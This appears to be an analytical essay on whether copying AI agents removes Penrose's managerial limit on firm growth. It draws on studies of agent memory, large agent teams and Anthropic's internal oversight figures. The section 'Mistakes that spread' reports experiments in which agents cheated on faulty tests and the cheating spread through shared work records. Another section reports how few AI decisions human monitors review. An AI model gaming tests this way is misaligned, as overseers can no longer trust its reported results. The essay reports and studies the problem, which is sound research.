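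That helps a firm that wants to stop cheating, but it suggests that notes preserve much less of an agent's experience than the conversation does. Notes might preserve useful skills better, since an agent would have more reason to write those down.

More detail does not always help, either. *REM* (2026), on memory for coding agents, cites evidence that abstract descriptions of a procedure transfer more reliably than detailed records of what an agent did. Its method turns each finished job into a document on how the agent found the fault, understood it, fixed it and checked the result. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) asks agents to write down general insights that could help with other kinds of programming. If general lessons transfer best, agents may at first pass on mainly what a firm can already put in a manual, whereas Penrose's newcomers also had to learn the particular circumstances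 of their firm.

*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (April 2026) observed that most work on agent memory had tried to improve a single agent, and that few studies had examined whether another agent could use its experience. The results so far come from short tasks, mostly in programming. What agents learn from these tasks is very different from what a manager knows, such as which customers pay late and why an earlier project failed.

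### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest example of agents working together is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published in September 2026. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

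OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company launched agents on 1 September, in separate groups, on all the prize problems still open and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a version of Navier–Stokes without the fluid's internal friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to the Navier–Stokes prize problem. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

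If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work. A human organization growing at the mentoring model's rate of 40% a year would take more than a decade to go from 100 people to 10,000. OpenAI did not have to train each agent separately, so mentoring did not limit the size of this group.

The agents also did not form a team in Penrose's sense, in which colleagues know each other from working together. Ten thousand agents make about 50 million pairs, but the agents sent only 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If each message went to one other agent, more than nine in ten pairs never communicated directly.

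People still did part of the planning. OpenAI's researchers chose which problem to focus on, gave different versions of it to different groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new instructions. The group that found the solution had received such instructions. The researchers also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model when it became available partway through.

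The result was unusually easy to approve because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Nobody had to read what 10,000 agents had written to find out whether they had succeeded. No such check exists for a plan to open shops in Brazil, and an overseer choosing between proposals from 10,000 agents would be very short of time.

It is also hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because the problems were different. The easier one took about seven months of agents' time in total, compared with up to 100 years for Navier–Stokes. A fair test would give the same problem to groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Few firms could spend that much on a single decision, so for most firms, money would limit the size of such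 a group long before mentoring did.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

In smaller experiments, teams of agents often did worse than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. Meeting the first target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

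With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

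Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part of the program, so the team was less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and fix the problem. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a document setting out what safety required. Naming a safety lead often helped even without the document.

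This result partly supports both sides of the argument about copying. A team of capable agents still needed someone to take responsibility for the whole, much as Penrose's firm needs managers who know and approve its plans. But the researchers could create that role with a few sentences of instructions, whereas a human team might need to work together for months first. The teams had nine to twelve agents, so the results don't show whether one lead could understand the work of thousands.

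Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that worked for different people but had to share something. In some of their 77 scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget. In others, programmers' agents competed to get their changes into a software release, or patients' agents sought appointments at a full clinic. The researchers compared each team with a single coordinator that served everyone. The results for one model, Claude Opus 5, were as follows:

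| What the agents shared | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of jobs completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

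Larger teams did not get more done on the computing budget. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. With one of OpenAI's models, the average rose only from 3.3 to 4. Large and small teams had different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause.

Simple instructions helped here too. Teams whose lead ranked jobs by value did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. At the clinic, the team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's, when agents were given three rules, one of which was to book the patient before ending the call. In the mentoring model, such rules are a written routine that reduces τ almost to zero.

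Penrose defined a firm by its common authority, which the agents in these teams lacked. An AI organization could give its agents a common authority, so it should avoid some of these failures, but it could still have trouble because its agents are so alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put agents in groups of nine, where each agent chose which service to use and a group could complete eight requests. Groups left some of this capacity unused, and in two of the models they did much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. The agents chose each service about equally often in both cases, but those given the same number tended to choose the same service at the same time.

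### Mistakes that spread

Patel wants copies of a manager to share everything they learn, but agents that learn from each other can also learn to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

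Human newcomers also learn by watching colleagues and may pick up bad habits that way. A fast-growing AI organization would have less time to catch a mistake before thousands of agents had seen it. However, most of these experiments used one model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so the results may differ for other work. The habit disappeared in the networks when the agents started a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so a firm could avoid much of the trouble by choosing its model carefully.

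### How much AI companies still depend on people

AI companies use agents more heavily than most firms, so they are a good place to look for a human limit on growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research and development AI does, how well people can oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. Claude, Anthropic's AI, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people only supervised.

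Claude did none of the work entirely by itself. The figures could also contain errors that a human rater would notice, because a separate instance of Claude rated the sample of about 15,000 tasks they are based on.

Human supervision of AI can be very limited. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other AI monitors flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, and people reviewed roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000. This monitoring lets a few people cover a very large amount of work, but Penrose would hardly have said that those people knew and approved it.

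In the overseer equation, the growth rate of output is the growth rate of the number of overseers plus that of output per overseer. The 26% of research tasks that Claude leads could raise output per overseer substantially. Suppose that all research tasks take equally long, and that people spend as much time as before on each of the other 74% and none on the 26%. Each person can then handle 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as many tasks, so output per overseer rises by 35%. Supervising the tasks Claude leads reduces this gain, but Claude's help with most of the others increases it.

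This gain comes only once. To raise output per overseer by a further 30% a year, continuously compounded, Anthropic would have to cut the share that needs people from 74% to about 55% after one year and 41% after two, or reduce the time people spend on each task.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In this approach, AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people still do part of the work.

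Speeding up one stage of work can also create a queue at the next. People at Anthropic still review the code Claude writes, according to the news site TokenFeed. If Claude writes code faster than they can review it, the bottleneck moves from writing to reviewing. An automated reviewer could take over some of this work, since it would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed. The queue is a managerial limit only if reviewing requires someone with experience at the company.

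### Why code is a poor measure of growth

Anthropic's most striking figure is the amount of code each engineer produces. It looks much less like a measure of growth beside other estimates of the company's progress:

| What changed at Anthropic | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per quarter, mid-2026 | 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Productivity, as 130 employees estimated it | Working without AI | 4 times |
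| Speed at which its AI models improve, October 2026 | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

The figure of eight comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. TokenFeed reports that Anthropic thinks eight almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain and that even four is somewhat too high. In August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

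The last row of the table comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. METR spent several months examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Globaia, which summarizes the findings, says METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers rather than by working alone. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

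A discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, shows how code can grow so much faster than research. Suppose that engineers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and that every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instantaneous, engineers could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, but they would produce only twice as much code.

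An eightfold increase therefore means that each project now uses at least four times as much code, or that the proportions are not fixed. Engineers may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones more often. They may also be writing programs they once would have thought not worth the trouble, or longer programs that do the same job. None of these would make the company eight times as large.

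Revenue is a better measure because customers have to want what the company makes. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison (2026) quotes. At that pace, it would grow about sevenfold in a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the company's longer-term growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold.

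These rates are far above the 40% maximum in the mentoring model, even though these companies still have human managers. But an AI company can serve another million customers largely by running more computers, without opening new offices and training managers to run them, so its revenue can grow much faster than its organization. To see whether the Penrose effect slows such a company, economists would need to know how many experienced managers it has, how much of their time each new project takes and which projects it postpones because they are busy.

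### Growth over several years

None of this evidence comes from a firm that has grown for several years under AI managers. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had a single goal and finished in under four days, so nobody had to keep them working together as their tasks changed. The other teams of agents worked on short, artificial tasks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have grown for years, but under human managers.

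Penrose's argument is about what happens after a firm has grown. An AI-run retail chain might open 100 shops in its first year by copying managers who already knew the business. In the second year it would have 180 shops to run, and the copies would have learned different things from different customers. If the chain could still grow as fast, in new countries as well as old ones, without people spending more time on each new shop, that would be strong evidence that copying had removed the managerial limit on growth. If it had to stop while its managers shared what they had learned or its owners caught up with what they had approved, the cause of the delay would matter as much as its length.

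Researchers could test part of this without waiting for such a firm. They could let one agent run a small business for a year, then give each of three new instances a similar business. One would have the first agent's full memory, another only its notes, and the third nothing. The differences in their results and in how much human help they needed would show how much of a manager's experience a firm can copy.
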